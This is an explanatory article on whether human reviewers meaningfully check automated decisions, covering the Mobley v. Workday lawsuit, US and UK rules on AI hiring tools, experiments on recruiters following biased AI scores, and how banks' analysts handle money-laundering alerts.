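The usefulness of an appeal also depends on what the software was judging. The ICO's older draft describes a financial company that uses software to remove applicants who don't meet its minimum criteria. The software is 99.9% accurate and the company receives 20,000 applications, so the ICO expects it to eliminate 20 suitable people. That figure assumes that all 20 errors are wrongful rejections, though some could be wrongful acceptances. A wrongly rejected applicant who knows that the software checks only the minimum criteria can see that it has made a mistake and say so.

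A candidate whose fit score for "resourcefulness" is 58, when the pass mark is 60, cannot know whether they deserved 65, so appeals are a much weaker safeguard for personality and behaviour scores. These tools also worried people most in the ICO's research on public attitudes. The people surveyed were generally comfortable with automated CV filtering.

Employers can automate some stages and leave others to recruiters, as long as they treat all candidates within a stage alike. For example, a company could automate its first sift, with safeguards, and then have recruiters properly review the remaining candidates. In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the study, the ICO also expects employers to test regularly for biased results and suggests that they consider monthly reviews.

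### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, a discrimination lawsuit has brought the question of who decides to court. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer turned him down. Four other applicants over 40 joined the age claim, saying they had applied for hundreds of jobs with almost no success.

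The applicants rely mainly on "disparate impact", the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory if it significantly disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. They argue that Workday's AI learns from employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce old biases. Some rejections arrived within hours, which they say raises doubts about whether a person had reviewed the applications, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. Judge Rita Lin has rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. No court has ruled on whether its tools put any group at a disadvantage.

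Workday denies wrongdoing. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control and human oversight. It added that the tools compare applicants' qualifications with the job requirements and are not trained to use or identify characteristics such as race, age or disability.

Workday's position is close to that of the employers in the ICO's study, except that Workday sells the software and the people who supposedly decide work for other companies. The court did not accept this as enough to end the case. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) summarises an earlier ruling, in which the court found that Workday was not an "employment agency" but could plausibly be an "agent" of the employers using its software, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

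Workday then argued that it does not recommend or screen out applicants. In her order of May 2025, Lin cited the company's description of its skills labels and its website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations". She reasoned that software can take part in a decision without being able to reject anyone automatically. An applicant whom Workday's AI labelled "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, provided the employer received the label.

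Lin also said that if the employer alone chooses the criteria and the software merely applies them, Workday is in the same position as a maker of spreadsheet software. In her example, an employer sorts applicants by age in Excel and refuses to interview anyone above a cut-off. The employer may well be breaking the law, but Excel's maker would not be liable as its agent.

A rejection within hours suggests that software was involved, but under this limit it falls outside the case if it came from a knock-out question that the employer wrote. To connect a fast rejection with Workday's AI, the applicants need records showing that the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, and what the employer received as a result.

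The order gave preliminary approval to a "collective" of people aged 40 and over, so applicants could be notified of the age claim and choose to join, and more than 15,000 did. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that in June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss the claims under California law. She also allowed a claim to proceed that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment to flag disabled applicants. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On 14 September, the applicants asked her to certify the lawsuit as a class action, which could cover far more people than have signed up.

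Workday responded with two filings on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which quotes both, lists the three features that the applicants now challenge:

- Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting.
- Spotlight measures how well an application matches the employer's requirements for a vacancy.
- Fetch searches past applicants and brings some of them to a recruiter's attention.

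A tool like Fetch can affect who is hired without rejecting anyone. If Fetch does not bring up a past applicant, the recruiter has nothing to approve or reject, and the applicant may never learn that there was a vacancy.

In its opposition to the class action, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It adds that two companies built the three features, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. In a separate motion to break up the age collective, Workday says there is "no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined.

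Workday also says that the applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. A rejection alone therefore doesn't show what the AI did. Judging by figures that BIN 1230 attributes to the applicants, employers made about one offer for every 13 applications submitted through Workday in 2024, so most applications would fail under any system. But Workday's comparison doesn't show that the features made no difference. That would require rejection rates for similar applicants with and without the AI.

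Workday argues that the applicants must show a significant disadvantage and connect it to a particular practice. But it says their expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include ages, and gave no opinion on causation. The court has not ruled on these arguments.

A hearing on both filings is set for 9 March 2027. It concerns whether the applicants can sue as a group, not whether the software discriminates. If the court breaks up the collective, as Workday wants, its members would have to bring their own cases.

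The ICO asks whether a person gave the decision meaningful consideration, so a recruiter who carefully reads every application takes the employer outside the rules on automated decisions. Lin's reasoning instead concerns whether the software took part. Such a recruiter would not necessarily take Workday out of the case, because the applicants complain that the AI's recommendations made them compete on unequal terms.

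### How American rules treat the recruiter

The United States has no federal law specifically on AI in hiring. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases a lower priority. Applicants can still bring such cases themselves, as Mobley has, and several states and New York City have their own rules. Under some of these rules, an employer can avoid duties by giving a recruiter a larger part in the decision.

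New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a tool meets this definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that treats the score as one modest factor among several is outside the law. Covered employers must obtain an independent bias audit every year and notify candidates in advance, but they do not have to let a person make the decision.

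The employer normally decides first how much weight the score carries, so enforcement matters a good deal. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". Mills reports that the auditors found misdirected complaints and superficial checks of employers' posted bias audits. The department responsible has promised to carry out most of the recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 for each repeat violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

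California has two sets of rules that differ in how they treat the recruiter's role. The Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to any automated system that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making", so they apply whether or not a person reviews the system's output. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years, which could help applicants who face an evidence problem like the one in *Mobley*.

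The state's privacy regulations, also completed in 2025, are closer to the UK's approach. They apply when a business uses technology to make significant decisions, including hiring, without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who rejects candidates marked red at a glance would probably fail this test too. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

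Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have let people appeal against an adverse decision and, where technically feasible, have a person review it. SB 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026, superseded that Act, so employers can't assume that the 2024 duties still apply.

Connecticut's SB 5 most directly addresses the argument that the software was to blame. Since 1 October 2026, employers there have been unable to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool. Mills calls this the strictest provision on employer liability in any state. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection.

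The Connecticut law covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, meaning that it "meaningfully alters" the outcome. That can include a ranking that a recruiter uses to choose whom to interview, even though the recruiter makes the choice. An employer could argue that its recruiters gave the ranking too little weight for it to alter the outcome, but it would need evidence of how they made their decisions. From October 2027, employers will also have to tell applicants what such a tool is for, what it is called, which categories of data it uses and how it assesses them.

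## Does a recruiter's review correct an unfair score?

A recruiter can correct an unfair score, but in the experiments so far, much of the unfairness has usually remained after the review. Recruiters seem to do better when they have something besides the score to judge by and can still consider candidates whom the software ranked low.

An unfair score disadvantages a group, such as women or older applicants, for reasons unrelated to the job. Because employers rarely learn how rejected candidates would have performed, researchers and regulators usually look for unfairness by comparing how often a process selects people from each group.

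### The four-fifths rule

The common American yardstick is the four-fifths rule, which comes from the guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under this rule, it is a warning sign if the less successful group's selection rate is below 80% of the more successful group's. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, caution that this is only a rule of thumb and may not suit the EU, because it reflects US practice.

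Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for 48 jobs. The AI shortlists 150 of the men (30%) and 90 of the women (18%). The women's rate is 60% of the men's, so the shortlist fails the test. A recruiter then fills the 48 places from the shortlist, and the table shows three possible results.

| | Men | Women | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's shortlist | 150 (30%) | 90 (18%) | 60% |
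| Final choice: gap shrinks | 26 (5.2%) | 22 (4.4%) | 85% |
| Final choice: gap stays | 30 (6.0%) | 18 (3.6%) | 60% |
| Final choice: gap widens | 34 (6.8%) | 14 (2.8%) | 41% |

Where the gap stays the same, the recruiter has chosen one in five of the shortlisted men and one in five of the shortlisted women. This recruiter has treated everyone on the shortlist alike, yet the final gap is exactly as wide as the AI's, because the ratios at the two stages multiply:

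overall ratio = ratio on the shortlist × ratio in the review

If the AI shortlists women at 60% of the rate for men, and the recruiter then chooses shortlisted women and men at equal rates, women's overall selection rate is still 60% of men's. To raise that ratio to 80%, the recruiter would have to choose shortlisted women at 1.33 times the rate of shortlisted men. This can happen without favouritism. If the AI held women to a higher standard, the shortlisted women will tend to be stronger than the shortlisted men, and a recruiter who judges on merit will choose a larger share of them. Choosing women simply to raise the ratio could itself be discrimination.

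Even the recruiter who narrows the gap between men and women does not help the women the AI left out. If the AI had shortlisted women at the same rate as men, the recruiter would have seen 60 more women.

The rule is unreliable when numbers are small. If two of the 22 women in the best case had lost their places to men, the ratio would have dropped from 85% to 71%. The rule also ignores qualifications, so a fair process can produce a low ratio. And a good overall ratio can hide unfairness to smaller groups. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment AI, describes Galdón-Clavell's audit of a seven-stage, partly automated public employment service. Across about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies, the groups looked equal overall, but there were disparities by salary, by age and for people who belonged to more than one group.

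### A warning that made little difference

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct an AI that they knew to be discriminatory (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). About half made hiring decisions and the rest made lending decisions.

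The applicants were just over 500 members of the public who spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and each person's total stood in for their performance at work. They also decided how much of a small loan they would repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI, one fair and one discriminatory. Both used each applicant's age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence, and the discriminatory AI also used gender and nationality.

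Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant did well. A third of them had no AI. The others saw the AI's overall grade for each applicant, on a five-step scale from two minuses to two pluses, and a grade for each characteristic the AI used. The researchers told them which AI they had and that they could ignore its grades. Those with the discriminatory AI were also warned that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

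The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, despite a clearer warning than most reviewers in a real company get. They did not follow either very often. When the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the widest gap in the experiment, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

The Commission's summaries give different impressions of this result. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) described them as "just as likely to follow advice" whether or not the AI was fair. Both statements fit the 55% figure, but a reader of the second could easily assume that the professionals followed the AI most of the time.

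Ignoring the advice led the human resources professionals to choose weaker performers. The people they chose without AI completed 59.1 sums on average, and those they chose with either AI completed 59.9. If they had always followed the recommendation, the average would have been 61.2 with the fair AI and 64.8 with the discriminatory one. These last two figures may be too high because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants.

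The effect on discrimination was different for gender and nationality:

- **Gender.** Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. The discriminatory AI strongly favoured men and pulled choices in their direction.
- **Nationality.** The discriminatory AI also favoured Germans, though less strongly, and the professionals who used it chose fewer Italians. The fair AI made no difference. German professionals were biased against Italian applicants without AI, and they remained so when they had an AI that took no account of nationality.

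It is less clear how far the discriminatory AI shifted choices on gender. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, says that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The detailed analysis in the full report is more cautious, describing a preference for women that weakened overall and reversed among male professionals.

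The professionals paid little attention to the AI but still picked up its bias. Their own bias towards women was only about four percentage points, so a weak influence in the other direction was enough to cancel it. Their frequent overrides did not protect anyone, because they overrode the fair AI just as often. A high override rate therefore does not show that reviewers are correcting the software's mistakes.

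Some of the overrides reflected preferences that the professionals had reported beforehand. The more strongly someone said they preferred women or Italians, the more often they chose such candidates. This link was about as strong with either AI as without one, so neither AI reduced the influence of people's preferences or helped them discriminate more precisely.

The professionals rated the discriminatory AI as no less fair than the other one, despite the warning. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, which suggests that asking reviewers how much they depend on a score is a poor way to measure their reliance. The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals, who tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

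The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary recruitment than its size suggests, because it used a summing task instead of a real job and gave the professionals only six facts about each applicant, with no CV or answers to consider.

### People who copied the AI's bias

An American experiment in which people read CVs found the opposite pattern of reliance. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 participants. The scenarios covered 16 occupations, half with high pay and status, such as nurse practitioner, and half with low pay and status, such as housekeeper.

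In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. All four were similarly qualified, and their names and membership of student or community groups signalled their race. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant picked him. Each remaining shortlist therefore had two people from one group and one from the other, and the researchers counted how often White candidates were in the majority.

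Participants made their first choice without AI. In the other scenarios, they saw AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated these recommendations but based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked CVs. In the severe condition, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table gives the estimated share of shortlists with a White majority.

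| AI recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant preference for either group when they had no AI or when its recommendations were balanced. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices matched its bias almost exactly. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured White candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time, so their review removed none of the bias. When the AI was severely biased, participants chose the group it favoured about 90% of the time for high-status jobs. The results under severe bias differed significantly from unaided choices, but some of those under moderate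 bias did not.

For high-status jobs, when the AI was moderately biased towards White candidates, participants selected non-White candidates at about 71% of the White rate. When the bias was severe, the figure fell to about 58%. Both ratios are below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. If participants had accepted every severely biased recommendation, the ratio would have been 50%, because the AI recommended only two people and the third place had to go to someone from the other group. The participants' own judgement therefore improved the ratio by only about eight percentage points.

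Distrusting the AI did little to protect participants from its bias. Those who called its recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-White ones. Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias shifted choices by only 4 points on average when it matched a familiar stereotype, with White candidates recommended for high-status jobs and non-White candidates for low-status ones. When the bias ran against the stereotype, their choices shifted by 49 points. Reviewers who watch for the usual kind of discrimination may miss a bias that takes an unexpected form.

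The experiment also tested a possible remedy by giving some participants an implicit association test before they saw the CVs and others the same test afterwards. In this test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their speed indicates how readily they connect, say, a racial group with high status. Many employers use such tests in bias training. Participants who took the test first were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

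That result is promising but weak. The overall interaction between task order and job status was significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The effect also did not clearly depend on what the AI recommended, so the test may have made people rely less on stereotypes without making them better at catching a biased AI. People's test scores did not predict their choices.

Wilson and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, and not all of them were recruiters. When asked about their hiring experience, participants most often said they had "a small amount". Experience made no detectable difference in an exploratory analysis, but this does not show how a professional would behave with a real vacancy to fill. All the candidates were men, and participants had nothing to gain or lose from their choices.

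### Why the two experiments disagree about reliance

Participants in the European experiment mostly relied on their own judgment, whereas the American participants showed something much closer to automation bias. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. The 55% figure is the share of choices between two individuals that matched the AI's strongest advice. The 90% figure is the share of shortlists in which the AI's preferred group had the majority, which a participant could reach just by accepting both recommended candidates.

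The two experiments also used different kinds of candidates. Wilson and colleagues deliberately made their four main candidates equally good, so participants had no strong reason to reject the AI's choice. A tight time limit also encouraged them to accept it. The European applicants differed in education, income and other traits that mattered to the professionals, who had just written down which ones they cared about. Neither experiment tested these explanations directly.

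Real shortlists contain both situations. A recruiter may have firm views about the best and worst candidates but struggle to separate the 30 in the middle, where a biased score could have the most influence. More importantly, reviewers did not accept the fair advice and reject the unfair advice in either experiment. They resisted both kinds in one and accepted both in the other.

### Recruiters who could look beyond the list

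The most encouraging evidence comes from recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has begun by showing them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers, one of whom works for the company, compared the results for men and women across 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025.

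The researchers divided women's selection rate by men's, as under the four-fifths rule. The recruiters used the AI's list for 37,070 of the vacancies and did not use it for the rest.

| How the candidates were selected | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no review | 71% |
| Recruiter's choices from the AI's list | 79% |
| Recruiter's own searches after using the list | 88% |
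| Everyone contacted when the recruiter used the list | 85% |
| Everyone contacted when the recruiter skipped the list | 81% |

The first row shows what would have happened if the system had automatically contacted as many of its top candidates as the recruiter eventually did. (Across all the vacancies, including those where the recruiter skipped the list, the figure was 70%.) Recruiters closed some of the gap by reviewing the list and narrowed it further by searching for people themselves. In the invented example, searching could help them find some of the 60 missing women.

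The share of women also rose at each stage of the recruiters' review. The ratio was 65% among recommended candidates whose short summaries a recruiter saw, 74% among those whose full details the recruiter opened and 79% among those the recruiter contacted. Jobindex hides names, photographs, dates of birth and gender from recruiters, so they could not easily have favoured women on purpose. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI may have learned its bias from older decisions, made when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

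Recruiters in this study decided for each vacancy whether to use the AI's list, often based on how difficult the job seemed and its industry. The difference between 85% and 81% may therefore reflect the kinds of jobs involved, and it does not prove that the AI made recruiters fairer. The comparison between the AI's list and the recruiters' choices from it is more reliable because it concerns the same vacancies.

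The ratios also compare the people contacted with everyone whose CV was available, whether or not they were qualified for the vacancy. If employers advertise many jobs for electricians and most electricians are men, recruiters will contact more men even if they treat everyone fairly. This can't explain the whole gap, since recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men in about 85% of the 87 job categories. The researchers had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names. Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired.

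### A bias the recruiter cannot see

All these studies looked for bias against groups that people already know to check. Language models can also favour candidates for a reason unrelated to who they are. Xu, Li and Jiang found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that models tend to prefer CVs they wrote themselves.

The researchers took 2,245 CVs written by people before generative AI was widely used. They had several language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, produce their own versions of each CV and then compare the versions. After adjusting for differences in quality, they estimated the bias towards a model's own version over the human one at 67% to 82% for most of the major models. The models were less consistent in favouring their own CVs over those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 clearly did so, but GPT-4o did not.

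Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to see how this could affect applicants. Candidates who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. The disadvantage was greatest in fields such as sales and accounting. These figures come from a simulation using models that AI companies have since replaced, so the size of the effect may be different now.

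A recruiter has almost no chance of correcting this bias by looking at a score, because a CV that scored 82 for its content looks the same as one that scored 82 for its style. Reading the CV would not help much, since the recruiter does not usually know which model, if any, the candidate used, and may also be impressed by polished writing. The four-fifths rule would not detect the bias either, unless one of the groups compared used the favoured model more often.

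The people who build the tool are better placed to reduce the bias. Xu and colleagues instructed the models to ignore where a CV came from and consider only its substance. They also combined a model's verdict with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These measures cut the bias by 17% to 63%, depending on the model and method.

### Judging an interview instead of a score

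ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) describes a large field experiment in the Philippines in which AI carried out job interviews but human recruiters assessed them. The experiment covered 48 job postings for entry-level customer service roles, handled by the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions. Applicants who passed an initial screening were randomly given a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two.

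Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report in *Voice AI in Firms* that human recruiters made the hiring decisions in all three groups, using the interview and a standardised test, so the experiment varied only who asked the questions. AI-led interviews led to job offers at a 12% higher rate than human-led interviews, contrary to what professional recruiters had predicted.

The recruiters do not seem to have lowered their standards, because the new employees stayed. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, citing the 2026 version of the paper, reports that the number of applicants who started work and the number who stayed for at least a month both rose by 18%. The comparison covered 53,660 of the 67,056 applications that the researchers randomised.

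In that later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) offer an explanation based on the transcripts. Human interviewers vary in what they ask and how they ask it, so some applicants get a better chance than others to show what they can do. The AI interviewed more consistently while still adapting to each person's answers, and this was associated with collecting more information relevant to the hiring decision.

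The recruiters in the Philippines, unlike the manager who glances at candidates flagged red, had to work out from an applicant's answers whether the person could do the job. They had no ranking to approve. A score combines the evidence and the judgement in one number, so a reviewer who sees only the number cannot tell which part is wrong. A reviewer who has the interview can at least notice when a good answer was rated low.

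Recruiters took about twice as long to review AI-led interviews as human-led ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. An employer that bought the software to save reading time may not welcome the extra work, although it no longer has to pay people to conduct the interviews.

The experiment does not prove that recruiters correct unfairness better when they judge evidence. Jabarian and Henkel did not compare recruiters who had interviews to recruiters who had scores, and their main results are about how many people were hired, not how the offers were divided between groups. The evidence could also be unfair. If a voice agent misunderstood applicants with a certain accent, it would collect poorer answers from them, and the recruiter would have no second interview for comparison. The experiment also covered only one type of job, in one country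 and with one recruitment company.

Some applicants may also drop out before a recruiter can judge them. Technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews in the Philippines. In another experiment, described in *Better Together* (2025), recruiters received each candidate's CV, a CV score and a report on an AI-led interview. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and about a quarter of the invited applicants completed it. If people with caring duties or a poor internet connection are more likely to drop out, the recruiter will be choosing from an unfair selection however carefully they read the reports.

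## Which decisions about a suspicious transaction are left to the analyst?

A bank's analyst mainly decides whether an alert deserves further investigation. A more senior officer usually decides whether to report the customer to the authorities, and managers may then have to decide whether to keep the account open. Software has often allowed or blocked the payment before any of them see it.

How much the analyst decides depends on which of two systems flagged the transaction. Payment-fraud screening checks a payment while the customer waits. Anti-money-laundering monitoring looks for signs that a customer is passing off the proceeds of crime as legitimate money. People often confuse the two, partly because the same transfer can trigger both.

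### Seconds for a payment, days for an alert

Fraud screening has to approve, delay or block a payment within seconds, which is too fast for an analyst to read the case. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* describes models that help to separate legitimate transactions from suspicious ones in real time. The software therefore makes the first decision by applying a threshold, and a person usually gets involved only after the bank has held or refused the payment. If the software approves a fraudulent payment, bank staff might not look at it until the customer complains.

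How soon a person gets involved matters a lot to an honest customer. Isabel, the New Zealand customer whose bank blocked her access, waited five days for a response. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks' defences against financial crime. Its *Financial Crime Guide Changes* (2024) mentions "a real-time human interface" for customers with security or fraud concerns, but only as something firms may consider.

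Money laundering often shows up only as a pattern across many transactions, so monitoring can run more slowly. In traditional systems, the bank processes its data overnight and alerts appear hours or days later, according to an article on the trade website Finextra. The money has often gone by the time analysts work through the alerts.

A fraud analyst can phone the customer to ask whether they made the payment, because the customer may be a victim. In a money-laundering case the customer may be a suspect, so the analyst must not reveal the investigation.

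From 10 July 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) requires banks to hold any transaction that they know or suspect involves criminal money until they have sent a report and followed any instructions from the authorities. If the authorities give no contrary instructions within three working days of the report, the bank may assess the risks and go ahead. If holding the transaction is impossible, or would probably help the suspects escape, the bank can carry it out and inform the authorities immediately afterwards.

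### One alert, from the software to the account

Suppose a café normally deposits about £6,000 in cash each month. Then, in two weeks, it deposits £28,000 and sends most of the money to a foreign company it has never paid before.

Monitoring software could catch the café's deposits with a fixed rule or a statistical profile. The FCA's *FCTR 4.3 Consolidated examples of good and poor practice* explains that a rule compares activity with a preset threshold or pattern, such as more than £20,000 in cash in a month. Profiling compares the activity with the customer's own history or with similar customers. The deposits would probably trigger both, and the system would open an alert.

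A first-level analyst compares the deposits with what the bank knows about the café. If the bank's file shows that the café has just taken over a busy second site, the analyst may close the alert. In *FCG 3 Money laundering and terrorist financing* (2024), a chapter of its guide for firms, the FCA warns against staff always accepting a customer's explanation at face value. It also acknowledges that many alerts will be false alarms, and asks how firms decide whether behaviour "really is suspicious".

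American regulators also distinguish a flag from a suspicion. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers illegally split up deposits to stay below that limit. In answers to common questions published in October 2025, FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime agency, and four other federal agencies said that transactions near the limit are not enough on their own to require a suspicious activity report. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer was trying to avoid the reporting rules.

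If the analyst cannot explain the café's deposits, the case goes to an investigator, who looks at linked accounts, previous alerts and the foreign company. Banks generally design these stages themselves. The law is more specific about who decides whether to file a report.

In the UK, bank staff who suspect money laundering must report it, and can do so to the bank's nominated officer. This officer considers all the available information and decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency (NCA). The same person is often the money laundering reporting officer, who oversees the bank's controls. Ropes & Gray's *Revisions to JMLSG Guidance*, which covers the industry's guidance for UK firms, says this officer must be free to deal with the NCA "on their own authority". A manager who wants to keep a profitable customer should therefore not be able to block a report.

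A nominated officer can dismiss reports or pass them on without properly assessing them. The FCA considers it poor practice to dismiss staff's concerns without documenting the reasons, or to send every internal report to the NCA without considering whether the activity is truly suspicious. It says these "defensive" reports are probably of little value. They protect the bank from being accused of keeping quiet, but they give the authorities more to read and put innocent customers in the authorities' files.

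Reporting the café and closing its account are separate decisions. A bank may keep a customer it has reported, or close an account without making a report. For high-risk customers, the FCA considers it good practice to have people outside the business relationship review the decision, and to escalate it to senior managers or a committee.

| Step | Who usually decides | What the record should show |
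|---|---|---|
| Alert | Software, using rules and thresholds set by staff | Which rule or score triggered it, and why the threshold is where it is |
| First-level review | Analyst | Why the analyst closed or escalated the alert |
| Investigation | Investigator | The evidence considered and the recommendation |
| Report | Nominated officer in the UK. In the EU, the compliance officer sends it. | Why the bank did or did not report |
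| Account | Manager, or a senior committee for high-risk customers | Why the bank kept or dropped the customer |

The last column describes what a well-run bank does, which is more than the law requires in some places. The EU's new regulation will require banks to record each assessment of a possible suspicion, including the information considered and the result, even if they make no report. They will normally have to keep the record for five years after the customer relationship ends. FinCEN and the other American agencies confirmed that US banks do not have to document a decision not to report. If a bank chooses to document one, a short statement will usually be enough.

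Letting analysts close alerts without a note saves work on thousands of harmless alerts, but it also makes missed cases harder to study. If the bank later learns that a café was laundering money, it can see from a note such as "second site opened" which fact misled the analyst. Without a note, it can't tell whether the analyst considered the alert at all.

Banks may have a legal reason to be careful about what they write down. Gilfix and Gicqueau, in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, argue that documented alerts and review decisions may affect claims about what a bank knew before it released a suspect payment. The record can help a bank if it reviewed the payment properly, but can count against it if it ignored a clear warning.

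### Sampling on both sides of a threshold

Analysts also help decide which cases reach them, because the bank uses their verdicts to check whether its thresholds are set correctly. Banks often test a threshold by sampling cases just above and just below it.

For example, a rule might flag business customers who deposit more than £20,000 in cash in a month. The bank would select 200 flagged customers who deposited between £20,000 and £22,000, and 200 unflagged customers who deposited between £18,000 and £20,000. Analysts would investigate all 400 as if each had been flagged. Ideally they wouldn't know which customers the rule had flagged, since that could influence their judgement.

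| Suspicious cases above the line | Suspicious cases below the line | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 200 | 10 of 200 | Lower the threshold, because the rule is missing similar cases |
| 12 of 200 | 0 of 200 | Keep the threshold |
| 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | Consider raising the threshold |

Even if a sample contains no suspicious cases, there may be many among the customers who weren't sampled. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of n cases contains none, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a sample of 200 customers, that is 1.5%, so if 40,000 customers fall just below the line, as many as 600 of them could be suspicious.

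The method also reveals nothing about customers far below the line, or about kinds of laundering for which the bank has no rule. The FCA, which fined HSBC £63,946,800, said some of the bank's thresholds made it almost impossible for a rule to identify suspicious activity. A sample from below the line might have exposed that. But HSBC had also failed to consider whether its rules covered the relevant risks, and to check that its systems were receiving complete and accurate data. Transactions worth billions of pounds were monitored incorrectly or not at all, which changing the thresholds could not have fixed.

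### What HSBC's later figures measure

HSBC has since adopted a machine-learning system sold by Google Cloud. In June 2023, Google Cloud announced that HSBC was finding two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity, with about 60% fewer alerts.

Those figures imply a large rise in precision. If the old system produced 1,000 alerts and analysts confirmed 20 of them (2%), the new one would produce 400 alerts and analysts would confirm 40 to 80 (10% to 20%). They would also spend much less of their time on honest customers.

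The figures come from the seller and its customer, who both had an interest in a good result. They are also weaker evidence of crime than the word "confirmed" suggests, because a bank's own investigators normally do the confirming. Courts convict only a small share of the people whom banks report, usually much later. Recall can't be calculated from the figures, because nobody knows how much laundering both systems missed.

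Banks cannot easily find out from the authorities which of their suspicions were right. Tosza (2025) explains in *Automated AML Compliance and AI* that the EU's financial intelligence units, the national agencies that receive banks' reports, do not have to give feedback on individual cases. They must give general feedback at least once a year, often in aggregated form. Withholding feedback on individual cases protects both investigations and customers, because a bank that learned of an official suspicion might close an account before any court had ruled.

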